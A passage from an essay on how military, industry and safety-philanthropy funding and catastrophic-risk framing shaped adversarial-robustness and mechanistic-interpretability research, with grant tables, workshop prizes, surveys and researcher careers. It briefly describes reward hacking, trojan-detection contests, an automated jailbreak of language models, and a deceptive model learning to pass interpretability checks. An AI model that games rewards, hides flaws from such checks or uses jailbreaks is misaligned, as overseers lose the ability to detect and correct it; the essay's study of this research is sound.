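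In March 2024, a DARPA official said the agency had passed some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the Defense Department. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, he described a sticker that might make a system mistake a tank for a school bus.

DefenseScoop also reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and, because the programme was ending, nothing for 2025. If earlier years cost about as much, the total would be in the tens of millions of dollars, but the programme's last year is a poor basis for estimating the others.

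### Industry money

Companies probably paid for robustness research mainly through salaries, which are hard to add up. For example, Google employed Goodfellow and Olsson in 2018, and its researchers later worked on new defences with DARPA-funded teams. Intel and IBM contributed staff to GARD and also received public money, which makes it impossible to fully separate military from industry funding.

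Some support went directly to early-career researchers. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab sponsored two "rising star" awards at AdvML, a 2021 workshop on adversarial machine learning. The awards recognized significant advances, particularly in the robustness and security of machine learning, and each winner would give a 30-minute talk. Such awards encourage researchers to stay in the field and help them get jobs, but give them no particular reason to think about catastrophic risk.

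### Robustness grants "as a means to improve AI safety"

From 2021, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made a series of grants to university researchers in adversarial robustness. It said the largest, to Aleksander Mądry at MIT, was for research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", and it used almost the same words for most of the others. It classified all of them under potential risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, also published notices of some of the grants.

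Cihang Xie at the University of California, Santa Cruz received his first grant in January 2021 and another grant two years later, according to Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)*. Robin Jia received a grant in August 2021, according to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*. Open Philanthropy first supported Aditi Raghunathan in the same month.

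| Recipient | University | Amount | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | Good Ventures |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dawn Song | Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
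| David Wagner | Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Good Ventures |
| Cihang Xie | Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | Santa Cruz | $114,000 | Good Ventures |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Berkeley | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy |

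The thirteen grants total about $5.5 million, and there may well be others. Most ran for three years. The total is a little over half of what the Pentagon requested for GARD's final year, so safety money was a modest part of the field's income even where it went to leading researchers.

Most of the recipients had already worked on robustness. Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras had written the 2017 paper on adversarial training with two others. Wagner had helped to expose the defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, and Hein had helped to build AutoAttack. The grants can't have brought these people into the field, but they may have brought in others. Xie's second grant covered salaries and other costs for two graduate students, and Raghunathan's first paid for her own postdoctoral research. Five of the grants were for "early-career research", by people who might later supervise students.

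Open Philanthropy explained an earlier, smaller gift more fully. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Machine Learning Security Research* records $100,000 for the cryptographer Dan Boneh and his PhD student Florian Tramèr, who later broke the thirteen published defences. According to the notice, machine learning security research examines worst-case performance, and the funder saw it as a promising way to ensure that models are "doing the right thing" in general. This is the first part of the argument that links small input changes to catastrophic risk. The gift was unrestricted, so Boneh and Tramèr could choose their own problem.

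Berkeley also received AI safety funding for robustness before 2021. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave Jacob Steinhardt $1,111,000 over three years to fund students working on robustness, on learning what people value and on other subjects, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. Steinhardt later worked on interpretability too, including a comparison of induction heads with function-vector heads.

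Open Philanthropy probably knew the weaknesses of the small-change problem. Catherine Olsson, alone or with a colleague, examined the case for at least six of the grants, and she had written in 2019 that an unsolved research problem is different from a real-world threat. Open Philanthropy could reasonably support work on such a problem if it expected the results, or the people, to be useful later. But it didn't explain in its short notices which it expected, or what the recipients should tell their students.

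More recent grants fund work closer to the dangers that worry the funder. Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI, the nonprofit whose researchers attacked KataGo, $12 million to pass on to other researchers. Some of the funded projects study jailbreaks, and Tramèr leads one on failures in superhuman systems.

### Money for interpretability

The safety community has funded some professors repeatedly, such as David Bau at Northeastern University. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy gave him $562,128 over two years for research on interpreting large language models. In September 2023, it awarded $116,072 to employ Sam Marks as a postdoctoral researcher in Bau's lab (*Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*). It later gave Bau another $1,095,017 for two more years. The 2023 grant's effect on hiring is unusually clear, though Marks might have found a similar job without it.

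Open Philanthropy was more specific about the problem in a grant to Harvard. It gave Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas $1 million over two years to study how far language models have developed internal models of the user and, in its words, "of themselves as distinct agents". Longterm Wiki's *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* dates the grant to January 2024. Whether a model represents itself as an agent is clearly relevant to the worry that it might pursue its own goals.

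These four grants total about $2.8 million, roughly half the total for the robustness grants in the table. Both lists are incomplete and omit one large award, so they don't show that Open Philanthropy cared less about interpretability. In April 2022 the organisation gave $14,459,002 to a range of projects, listed in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Bau was among the recipients, but the list gives no individual amounts. Others worked on measuring risks, improving human feedback and making models truthful.

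The 2021 invitation to apply for that money is the best evidence that a funder presented its reasons directly to researchers. Anyone, including people outside universities, could apply for up to $750,000 over up to two years. Open Philanthropy included a section on the risks of advanced AI by two of its staff, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who warned that their view might not represent the whole organisation. A machine learning researcher looking for a grant would therefore have come across an argument about alignment before writing a proposal. Some may have found it persuasive, while others may only have learned which terms to use in their applications.

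Fellowships can reach people before they have a lab. MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pays newcomers to do a research project for a few months under an experienced mentor. Interpretability is one of its main subjects. Open Philanthropy gave $1,538,000 towards the programme in November 2022, through AI Safety Support. MATS can affect all three things at once, since it pays the participants, a mentor helps choose the problem, and the people around them talk about catastrophic risk. It also attracts applicants who already know what "alignment" means, so many of its recruits were probably already concerned about that risk.

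Open Philanthropy also spent about $1 million on PhD students (*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class*) and gave Percy Liang at Stanford $1.5 million that same year. It hoped Liang's grant would help "build a pipeline for younger researchers" in alignment, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker associated with effective altruism, supported a new academic lab that it predicted would attract promising junior researchers and change how more senior ones thought (Long-Term Future Fund, *May 2021*, 2021). Both funders wanted to bring people into the field, but statements made when awarding grants are not evidence that the grants worked.

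Public funding for interpretability began before the "mechanistic" label existed. DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, paid teams to build systems that could explain their outputs to users, so that an analyst, for instance, could judge when to trust a system's advice. This was interpretability in a broad sense, and much of it belonged to the tradition from which Olah had wanted to distinguish his own work, so we can learn fairly little from it about how military funding would have affected mechanistic interpretability.

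The largest sums for mechanistic interpretability have probably gone to teams inside AI companies, above all Anthropic. Spending by such a company is hard to classify as either industry or safety money, because the company needs to sell its products but its leaders also openly worry about catastrophic risk. The list of safety funders in *Funding*, last updated in March 2026, also includes Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, which was offering $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability research on detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in language models. This topic is close to the central concerns of alignment, and an applicant who only wanted to study a toy circuit would have to explain how the work was relevant.

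### Was it the funder or the field?

Sorting the main cases by field and by funder gives a rough comparison.

| | Military and industry | Funders concerned with catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | GARD, with Intel, IBM and Google | Open Philanthropy's grants to Mądry, Wagner, Kolter and others |
| Interpretability | DARPA's Explainable AI programme, mostly outside mechanistic work | Open Philanthropy's grants to Bau, Wattenberg and Viégas; MATS |

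A student whom Open Philanthropy supported in Mądry's lab and a researcher on Intel's GARD team were both trying to make models withstand attacks, but they had different funders. If the funder made the difference, the student should have been more likely to end up thinking about catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy also funded Bau's students, who worked in a different field from Mądry's. If the field made the difference, Bau's students should have been more likely than Mądry's to take catastrophic risk seriously.

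Grant documents record what funders wanted but very little about what students came to believe, so they can't settle the matter. They are more informative about the choice of problem. DARPA seems to have pushed robustness researchers harder towards realistic attacks than Open Philanthropy did. It required physical attacks, several kinds of input and an independent evaluation team, while Open Philanthropy's grant notices mostly just name adversarial robustness, though it may have asked for more in private. Even so, most research on image classifiers continued to study small pixel changes. Neither funder appears to have had much influence on that problem, which thousands of people already knew how to work on and publish about.

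This is some evidence for the importance of the field, but the comparison isn't fair. By January 2021, robustness was a large field with settled habits, while mechanistic interpretability was still a small community. A million dollars could shape the younger field much more, because one grant might support a noticeable share of the people in it. So the difference may have come from timing, and a safety funder that had started funding robustness in 2014 might have had more effect.

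The lower left of the table is also nearly empty. To separate the funder's effect from the field's, we would want a group of mechanistic interpretability researchers who received military money and heard only military reasons for the work. DARPA's Explainable AI programme is a poor substitute because its researchers mostly asked different questions. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that researchers adopted the "mechanistic" label partly because funders looked for it. The two effects are therefore even harder to separate, since funding may influence who counts as being in the field.

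Another difficulty is that funders choose whom to support. If many students in labs with safety money later worked on catastrophic risk, the grants might not be the cause. Open Philanthropy might have picked professors who were already sympathetic, and concerned students might have applied to those professors for that reason. A comparison with labs that narrowly missed a grant would be more convincing, especially if someone had surveyed students' views before the decision and again several years later. Funders know which applicants they rejected, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

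Students may never hear the safety argument behind a grant, even an influential one. A professor can mention "AI safety" in a report to the funder and discuss only robust accuracy in the weekly meeting. It is also possible for a professor with only military funding to talk with students about human extinction over lunch.

Raghunathan's case shows how hard it can be to attribute a researcher's interests to one funder. She took her doctorate under Liang, whose research Open Philanthropy had supported since 2017, and then received the Berkeley grant. Her ICLR speaker biography, *Aditi Raghunathan*, lists Schmidt Futures, Apple, Google and Open Philanthropy as funders of her group at Carnegie Mellon. A student in that group could have worked on the same problem with money from any of the four, and might never have known which one paid the stipend.

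## Stating the link to catastrophic risk openly

Students may never learn why a funder paid for a project, but researchers can state their field's purpose in the papers, tutorials and talks that newcomers already use. Alignment framing here means telling newcomers that the field aims to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Using the word "safety" isn't enough, because DARPA used it when discussing cars and infrastructure.

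A group may advertise a defence against small pixel changes as a step towards aligned AI, even if the defence would make no difference to a dangerous system. People who never mention catastrophic risk can also do useful work. Still, stating the link openly may affect who joins a field, what they come to believe and which problems they pick.

### Two communities with similar methods

Saphra and Wiegreffe's 2024 history of language model interpretability is the closest thing to a comparison. It describes two communities with largely similar methods, one of which belonged to academic natural language processing. People often joined the other because of arguments about existential risk, the extreme form of catastrophic risk in which humanity dies out or never recovers.

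The academics started first. In 2018 they held a workshop called BlackBoxNLP, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics conferences. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect information such as grammar in a model's internal activity. They also studied which words a model's attention heads connected, and linked single neurons to features such as sentiment, often checking the link by interfering with the model. By 2019 they knew that a badly designed probe could seem to find more information in random representations than in trained ones. Mechanistic interpretability researchers later faced the same problem.

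The second community came from outside language processing, and some of its members from outside machine learning. Many thought that language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models better would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some in the alignment community argued against publishing because the findings might help others build dangerous systems sooner. Many academics did not know that this community was growing.

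When the newcomers began to publish at conferences, several academics complained on social media that they were reinventing old tools. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackBoxNLP, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of work on its topic. Another example is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity from a different input to see whether the output changes. In a popular guide for beginners, Neel Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but others had applied it to neural networks in 2020. He also counted the technique as mechanistic interpretability, but not the 2022 paper, and wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste.

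Despite this friction, many academics adopted the "mechanistic" label. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with much of the recent growth in interpretability research and with its new popularity. They quote a Cornell professor who observed that the people most excited about mechanistic interpretability had not yet started a PhD.

The framing does not seem to have strongly guided the choice of problems, since the two communities mostly studied similar things. Researchers who worried about extinction and researchers who were curious about grammar both examined attention heads and neurons. The remaining differences are not obviously about danger either. The academics make more use of linguistics and the theory of abstract machines, while the newcomers are more interested in circuits and in how abilities form during training. The framing seems to have brought in people and energy, but at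 first it also helped cut those people off from useful earlier work.

This comparison has serious limits. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the academic tradition before the communities met, so they are participants as well as historians. They don't count careers, so we can't tell how many people in either community went on to work on catastrophic risk. They also sorted papers by the lead authors' background and contacts. Anyone who entered through the alignment community counts as "mechanistic" by definition, so the link between the mechanistic community and concern about AI is partly circular. The newcomers also had their own funders and training programmes, such as MATS, so the framing was not the only difference.

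Saphra and Wiegreffe describe another drawback of the framing. Some people in the alignment community doubt that mechanistic interpretability will help much with catastrophic risk. If most of the community came to share that doubt, many researchers might leave and some of the funding might disappear, even if the science was going well.

### Robustness as a safety problem

Robustness research also had links to AI safety, some of them older than the "mechanistic" label. In 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues set out five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei and Olah later helped to found Anthropic and to make the case for interpretability in terms of extreme risk, but in 2016 they were much more restrained. They and their colleagues wrote that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios", such as a superintelligent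 agent with the wrong goal, to discuss accidents productively. They thought such scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation.

Their restraint probably suited the audience. Conn (2016) watched all four of that summer's White House symposia on AI and noticed how often researchers stood up to insist that talks should cover only short-term issues. She described this in *Transcript*, a published interview with Amodei and Seth Baum for the Future of Life Institute.

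"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) briefly discusses adversarial examples under "reward hacking", in which a system finds an unintended way to earn its reward. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. For more abstract goals, developers may need a neural network to judge whether the robot has succeeded, and adversarial examples can fool neural networks. Amodei and his co-authors suggested adversarial training as one remedy, but added that it could address only a subset of the possible reward hacks.

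OpenAI's 2017 article on adversarial examples made a bolder connection. It described the hardest question in AI safety as how to make systems much more intelligent than people behave as their designers intend. It then pointed out that even simple algorithms already do things nobody intended. For example, a program playing Pong moved its paddle down instead of up after someone changed the image too slightly for a person to notice. The article invited machine learning researchers to design defences and suggested that interested readers apply to OpenAI. A newcomer would have learned that some people worry about superhuman AI, but the article hardly explained how a defence for a Pong program would help control such a system.

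Others called adversarial examples a safety problem without framing them as an alignment problem. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, introduced them in a series on key concepts in AI safety that also has a brief on interpretability. Its stated reason was that machine learning is spreading to areas where failures could cause significant harm.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sets out a broader research agenda that emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks". A long-tail risk is a rare event with severe consequences, such as the stock market crash of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped out about a trillion dollars of value within minutes. The agenda has four parts: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the use of machine learning against outside threats such as cyberattacks.

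Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that this work had to start early. They cited an estimate that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. The internet's designers gave little thought to security, and decades of patches have not fixed the problem. Expert review also takes time. In the 19th century, mathematicians accepted a proof of the four colour theorem for years before someone found the flaw.

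The agenda advised robustness researchers not to concentrate too heavily on any one simplified problem, including small Lp changes, and suggested they study attacks whose form the defender doesn't know in advance. It also proposed defences that the usual benchmarks leave out, such as comparing images from a car's cameras to find inconsistencies. This is good advice, and an interest in rare disasters naturally leads to it, but researchers didn't need the catastrophic-risk framing to see the problem. Gilmer and his colleagues had given similar advice in 2018 for ordinary security reasons.

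OpenAI had used robustness to interest machine learning researchers in safety, but by 2023 some robustness researchers were trying to persuade the safety community to take robustness more seriously. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, by researchers at FAR.AI, says this community had often assumed that adversarial robustness would be solved naturally.

### Prizes for thinking about the danger

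Three of the four people who wrote the 2021 agenda, Hendrycks, Carlini and Jacob Steinhardt, helped to organise a workshop at NeurIPS in December 2022. The announcement on LessWrong, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, described it as the first workshop at a top machine learning conference, to the organisers' knowledge, to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risk. Half of the $100,000 in prizes was for the best papers. The other half was for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk, which required engaging with existing arguments about the risk or with strategies to reduce it.

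NeurIPS's own listing, *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, introduced the same event more mildly, referring to "long-term and long-tail safety risks". People who found the workshop in the conference programme would have got a different first impression from those who read about it on the forum.

The prize for explaining the connection to catastrophic risk was an unusually direct attempt to change researchers' orientation. Some robustness researchers might have read the arguments for the first time in order to enter, while others might have finished their papers first and then looked for a plausible paragraph to add. Someone would have to ask the entrants what they worked on afterwards to tell these cases apart, and the organisers don't appear to have published such a follow-up.

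The ML Safety Newsletter advertised several other competitions that year. The most relevant offered $50,000 for detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that appear only under certain conditions. Hendrycks and his co-authors give the example of a face recognition system that controls entry to a building and works normally, except that it lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Contestants had to work out whether a network contained a trojan without knowing the trigger.

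Like a robustness leaderboard, this contest had a shared task and a score, but the task was close to a central worry about loss of control. Contestants had to look for bad behaviour in a system that seemed fine in ordinary tests, and they would have practised this even if they had read nothing about catastrophic risk. The task resembles the real problem imperfectly, though, as does the audit for a planted hidden goal.

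SafeBench, a later competition funded by Schmidt Sciences, opened in March 2024 and offered prizes for benchmarks that measure AI safety empirically, according to the Center for AI Safety's *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement*. Robustness was one of its four categories. It attracted nearly 100 submissions, and eight winners shared $250,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how easy it was to use, and how beneficial progress on it would be. RobustBench's organisers did not have to say how beneficial progress on robustness to small pixel changes would be.

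### Rooms full of posters

A researcher on an AI safety forum recalled conferences with whole rooms of posters about small variations on Lp attacks and defences. He recalled that nearly all of them claimed the work would help AI safety, alignment, robustness or generalisation, and he thought nearly all of these claims were wrong.

He doubted that adversarial training leads to aligned AI, partly because it protects poorly against other kinds of attack. Developers also train a model on the errors they can find, which may leave only the errors they can't find. He saw adversarial training mainly as a way of making models more capable, since it removes errors that developers would want to fix anyway. Still, he thought it had some place among the tools of machine learning, and accepted that a strong enough adversary with a wide enough range of attacks might eventually produce a very robust model.

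This is one person's memory, and he did not count the posters. He also grouped together claims of very different strength. A defence against small pixel changes, for example, does make a model more robust in one narrow sense, even if it has nothing to do with alignment. But if he is even roughly right, many robustness researchers had learned that it was worth mentioning safety on their posters, even though safety had little effect on which problems they chose.

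### Which arguments machine learning researchers liked

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, tested several ways of presenting the case for AI safety. They randomly selected people who had published at three leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and about 28 took part. The same people read or watched eight short introductions in a set order. They rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Combining the ratings gave this order:

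1. Jacob Steinhardt, "More Is Different for AI" (the first posts in the series)
2. Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" (a talk)
3. Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns"
4. John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment"
5. Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine"
6. Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" (a talk)
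7. Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning"
8. Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" (a talk)

The participants tended to prefer technical material by machine learning researchers. Some commented that they disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or fear, and asked for empirical evidence. Gates and Burns noted that people in effective altruism tend to like the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, which came last. They concluded that the safety community's favourite introductions may not work well on machine learning researchers.

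Gates's talk came second, which complicates the idea that the framing puts these researchers off. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* pointed out that the talk is about alignment and existential risk throughout, whereas Steinhardt's posts make no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mention alignment. The commenter guessed that a typical researcher would finish Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, but that someone who watched the talk would at least know that alignment is a real research area and why people worry about it.

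Gates replied that they had no data on what researchers thought afterwards. Gates considered it an important open question how far researchers need to think in terms of existential risk to make useful progress on alignment. Another reader thought that uncontroversial material might make people more receptive to the stronger argument months later. Someone else worried that this approach could lead people to choose arguments because they are persuasive rather than true.

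The test has other weaknesses besides its small size. The participants knew that Gates had helped write the survey and given one of the talks. Everyone saw the introductions in the same order, so earlier ones could have affected the ratings of later ones. Researchers may also have reacted to who was speaking. One reader suggested testing this by swapping the names on the essays, but Gates doubted they would have the time and money. The results are decent evidence about taste, but very little evidence about whether any of the eight introductions changed what someone believed or worked on.

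### The case against the framing

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that people now connect AI safety too closely with existential risk. It warns that researchers who care about safety for other reasons may feel excluded, and that the public may think AI safety is only about extreme scenarios. People who don't believe in those scenarios may also resist safety measures they would otherwise have accepted.

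To find out what safety researchers study, one review searched two large databases of academic papers on 1 November 2023 for terms related to AI together with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". It narrowed the search to stages in a system's life, such as design and operation. It also used 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, to find related work. Removing duplicates left 2,666 papers from the databases and 117 from the second search. The review then excluded papers that gave no clear safety motivation or that applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

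Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own reward, and included a few papers that directly discussed existential risk. Adversarial attacks were the third smallest group, but had their own cluster in a map of which terms appeared together. Much of the literature resembled ordinary safety engineering, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh propose describing AI safety that way. They don't want people to stop studying existential risk, which they call a significant area of research and policy debate.

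The review is good evidence that a lot of safety research doesn't depend on the framing, but it isn't evidence that the framing drives people away, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not ask anyone why they had joined or avoided the field. Their search also affects the proportions. The word "robust" brings in many papers about noisy data whose authors may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge leaving out the forums, where mechanistic interpretability researchers had mostly published until a few months before the search.

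Some other evidence does suggest that talk of existential risk can put people off, especially the complaints of Gates and Burns's participants and the scenes Conn described in 2016. Amodei reports "substantial cultural resistance in academia" to mechanistic interpretability, and says he heard that a major conference rejected a popular workshop on the subject for reasons that looked like a pretext. But he doesn't blame the framing, and the resistance may have come from how the field treated earlier research. The academics Saphra and Wiegreffe quote complain about ignored or rediscovered work, not about existential risk. If the community had recruited in the same way but cited its predecessors, it might have met much less hostility.

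### How a stated reason can guide research

The main reply to Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh is that people who never hear why a field matters can't use that reason to choose which problems to work on. A student who knows only that interpretability is interesting has no special reason to prefer searching for hidden goals to studying how a model adds numbers.

Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* shows how the reason for doing interpretability research can affect how people do it. Amodei compares judging a possibly deceptive model by its behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He therefore wants interpretability to work like a test set, the data that developers keep out of training so that they can check a model fairly. If developers trained a model to get good results from an interpretability tool, it might learn to pass the tool's checks while keeping the problem.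 Even repeatedly adjusting the training based on the tool's results would gradually make the test less reliable.

A researcher who wanted only a better-performing model might see an unwanted feature in an interpretability tool and train the model until the feature disappears. This looks like an obvious improvement unless the researcher has thought about deception and can see why it could be dangerous. The framing can therefore affect how relevant the work is to catastrophic risk, even when two researchers use the same tool on the same model.

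The essay is also a fairly complete example of open framing. Amodei explains the danger before the history of the field, and only then asks people to join. He also gives reasons to join that don't depend on the danger. He tells neuroscientists that artificial networks are much easier to collect data from than brains. He says that banks can't use some models because the law requires them to explain their mortgage decisions, and that better explanations could help biologists learn from models that predict protein structure. A reader who finds talk of extinction far-fetched still has several reasons to work on interpretability, which partly answers the worry about exclusion.

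He also acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world conditions. He wrote that some people found the theoretical arguments compelling while others found them "laughably unconvincing", and that he could sympathise with both reactions. He thought any clear proof of the danger would most likely come from interpretability, so a sceptic who wanted to settle the question would also have a reason to work in the field.

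## Where the entrants went

Many people in mechanistic interpretability worry about catastrophic risk, but the field may not have caused that worry. Some read about AI catastrophe first and then looked for a research area where they could help. Counting the worried researchers a few years later doesn't show how much is due to selection (the field attracting people who were already concerned) and how much to influence (the field making people concerned).

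### Selection and influence in numbers

In a made-up example, Field A attracts 5,000 people, none of them concerned about catastrophic risk, and 2% of them become concerned as a result. Field B attracts 300 people, and 240 of them end up concerned, but 200 of those were concerned before they came.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| People who joined | 5,000 | 300 |
| Concerned before joining | 0 | 200 |
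| Became concerned in the field | 100 | 40 |
| Concerned at the end | 100 | 240 |

Field A changed 100 people's minds and field B changed 40. But a visitor to both fields' conferences would probably think field B was the better way into AI safety, because it has more than twice as many concerned people.

Field B still persuaded a larger share of its unconcerned members, 40% of 100 people, against 2% in field A. But those 100 people had chosen to work among colleagues who talk about catastrophe, so they were probably more open to the argument than a typical member of field A. The 40% rate therefore doesn't show that field B could have persuaded 2,000 of field A's members.

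Field B also employed the 200 people who were already concerned. How much this helped depends on what they would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe directly. If 150 of them would have found equally useful safety jobs elsewhere, field B added only 50 of them to the safety workforce.

Nobody seems to have surveyed newcomers in a way that would fill in such a table for robustness and interpretability. The closest evidence is a comment by someone who ran ARENA, a programme that teaches engineering skills for AI safety. ARENA asked participants how their views on AI safety had changed. Some had become more positive about mechanistic interpretability and some more negative, but their views of technical safety research as a whole had improved more consistently. The comment gives no numbers, and the participants had already applied to a safety programme, so they resemble the 200 more than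 the 100.

### Counts of people and papers

In 2025, a member of an AI safety forum listed 70 organisations doing technical AI safety research and estimated how many people worked full time on it at each, for a total of about 600. They estimated that another 500 or so worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. Their 2022 estimates were 300 and 100, but the later list included more organisations, so some of the growth comes from better counting.

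Interpretability was one of the three largest categories of technical work. The list grouped robustness with jailbreaks, the supervision of very capable models and other topics, so there is no separate figure for robustness to compare with interpretability's.

The numbers are also rough. The author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what they called an intuitive guess. Readers found an organisation listed twice, and one thought the figure for Google DeepMind was too low. Another reader pointed out that the author kept revising past estimates upwards, and calculated that the current total might be too low by 50% to 100%. A list of safety organisations probably misses most university researchers in robustness, many of whom may never have described their work as AI safety.

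Counts of papers have the opposite problem, because they include much work by people with no connection to the safety community. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of the scientific literature that groups papers by citation. They searched it for groups whose papers often used safety-related terms, read the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each, and estimated from a random sample how much of each group was relevant. They kept three groups on robustness and two on interpretability.

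| Subject of the group | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness: adversarial examples, poisoned data, hidden triggers | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness: testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability: various methods, mostly for neural networks | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability: extracting decision rules from networks | 1,483 | 79% |

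These shares, each with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, imply about 5,600 relevant papers on robustness and 4,200 on interpretability. Robustness was ahead, but by less than its reputation as the much larger field would suggest.

Very little of this interpretability research was mechanistic, though. Toner and Acharya identified the groups before August 2021, only months after the end of the article series that gave mechanistic interpretability its name. The most cited interpretability paper by far, from 2014, presented a method for visualising what image networks respond to. Toner and Acharya also left out a group of papers on language models that mixed research on how models represent language with research on building better models. That group probably included some of the academic work that mechanistic researchers later rediscovered.

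Some European researchers may have entered interpretability for legal reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The United States led in both fields, but the European Union was a close second in interpretability, while Chinese researchers were much more active in robustness. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 data protection law may be part of the reason, because it might give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Lawyers disputed what the law required, but even the possibility of such a right could have encouraged European researchers to work on explanations.

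The two counts fit the idea that robustness reached widely outside the safety community and that interpretability attracted a larger share of the people inside it. They don't show how anyone's views changed.

### Five careers that began in robustness

Individual careers give some idea of what moved people, though the record usually contains jobs and publications, not the moment when someone became worried.

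Catherine Olsson was interested in AI safety early. According to a podcast page from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, she left a doctorate in computational neuroscience to become a research engineer at Google Brain, and had also worked at OpenAI. At Google she helped organise the birds-and-bicycles contest. She also wrote *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, a guide for engineers who wanted to enter technical safety research. 80,000 Hours published it in November 2018, according to its *Topic archive*.

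In a forum discussion, Olsson described other researchers working on subjects such as interpretability, robustness and adversarial examples who turned out to be motivated by the long-term future, although they weren't on a "safety team". They recognised one another by the phrases they used. Evidently, some people in robustness research were already concerned about the long-term future, though their job titles didn't show it.

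Olsson later assessed robustness grants for Open Philanthropy and then studied induction heads at Anthropic, where LLMpeople, a directory of AI researchers, still listed her in March 2026. She was already helping others enter AI safety by 2018, so these later jobs cannot explain her concern about it. Her experience in robustness may have made her more useful to a funder choosing among robustness researchers.

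Aleksander Mądry's move came later and was more abrupt. He was a professor at MIT with a large Open Philanthropy grant when OpenAI chose him to lead its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI announced the team in October 2023 and moved him to other research the following summer. The grant may have strengthened his interest in catastrophic risk, but he probably moved when he did mainly because language models had improved enormously since 2021 and OpenAI had created a new senior job.

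Zico Kolter stayed at Carnegie Mellon University and joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, later becoming chair of its safety and security committee. The connection with his field is more direct in his case, because he had studied how models fail under attack, which had become a practical concern for companies like OpenAI. In 2023 he and his colleagues published an automated attack that got several leading language models to answer requests they were meant to refuse.

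Nicholas Carlini, who had spent years showing that published defences didn't work, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Willison reports in *Career Update* that Carlini left partly because he was frustrated by how hard it had become to publish his research. His views on AI were another reason. He wrote that AI would be transformative, and that avoiding a future that puts everyone's safety and security at risk would take a lot of progress soon. He had also co-written the 2021 agenda on long-term risks, so his interest in safety predated the move by several years.

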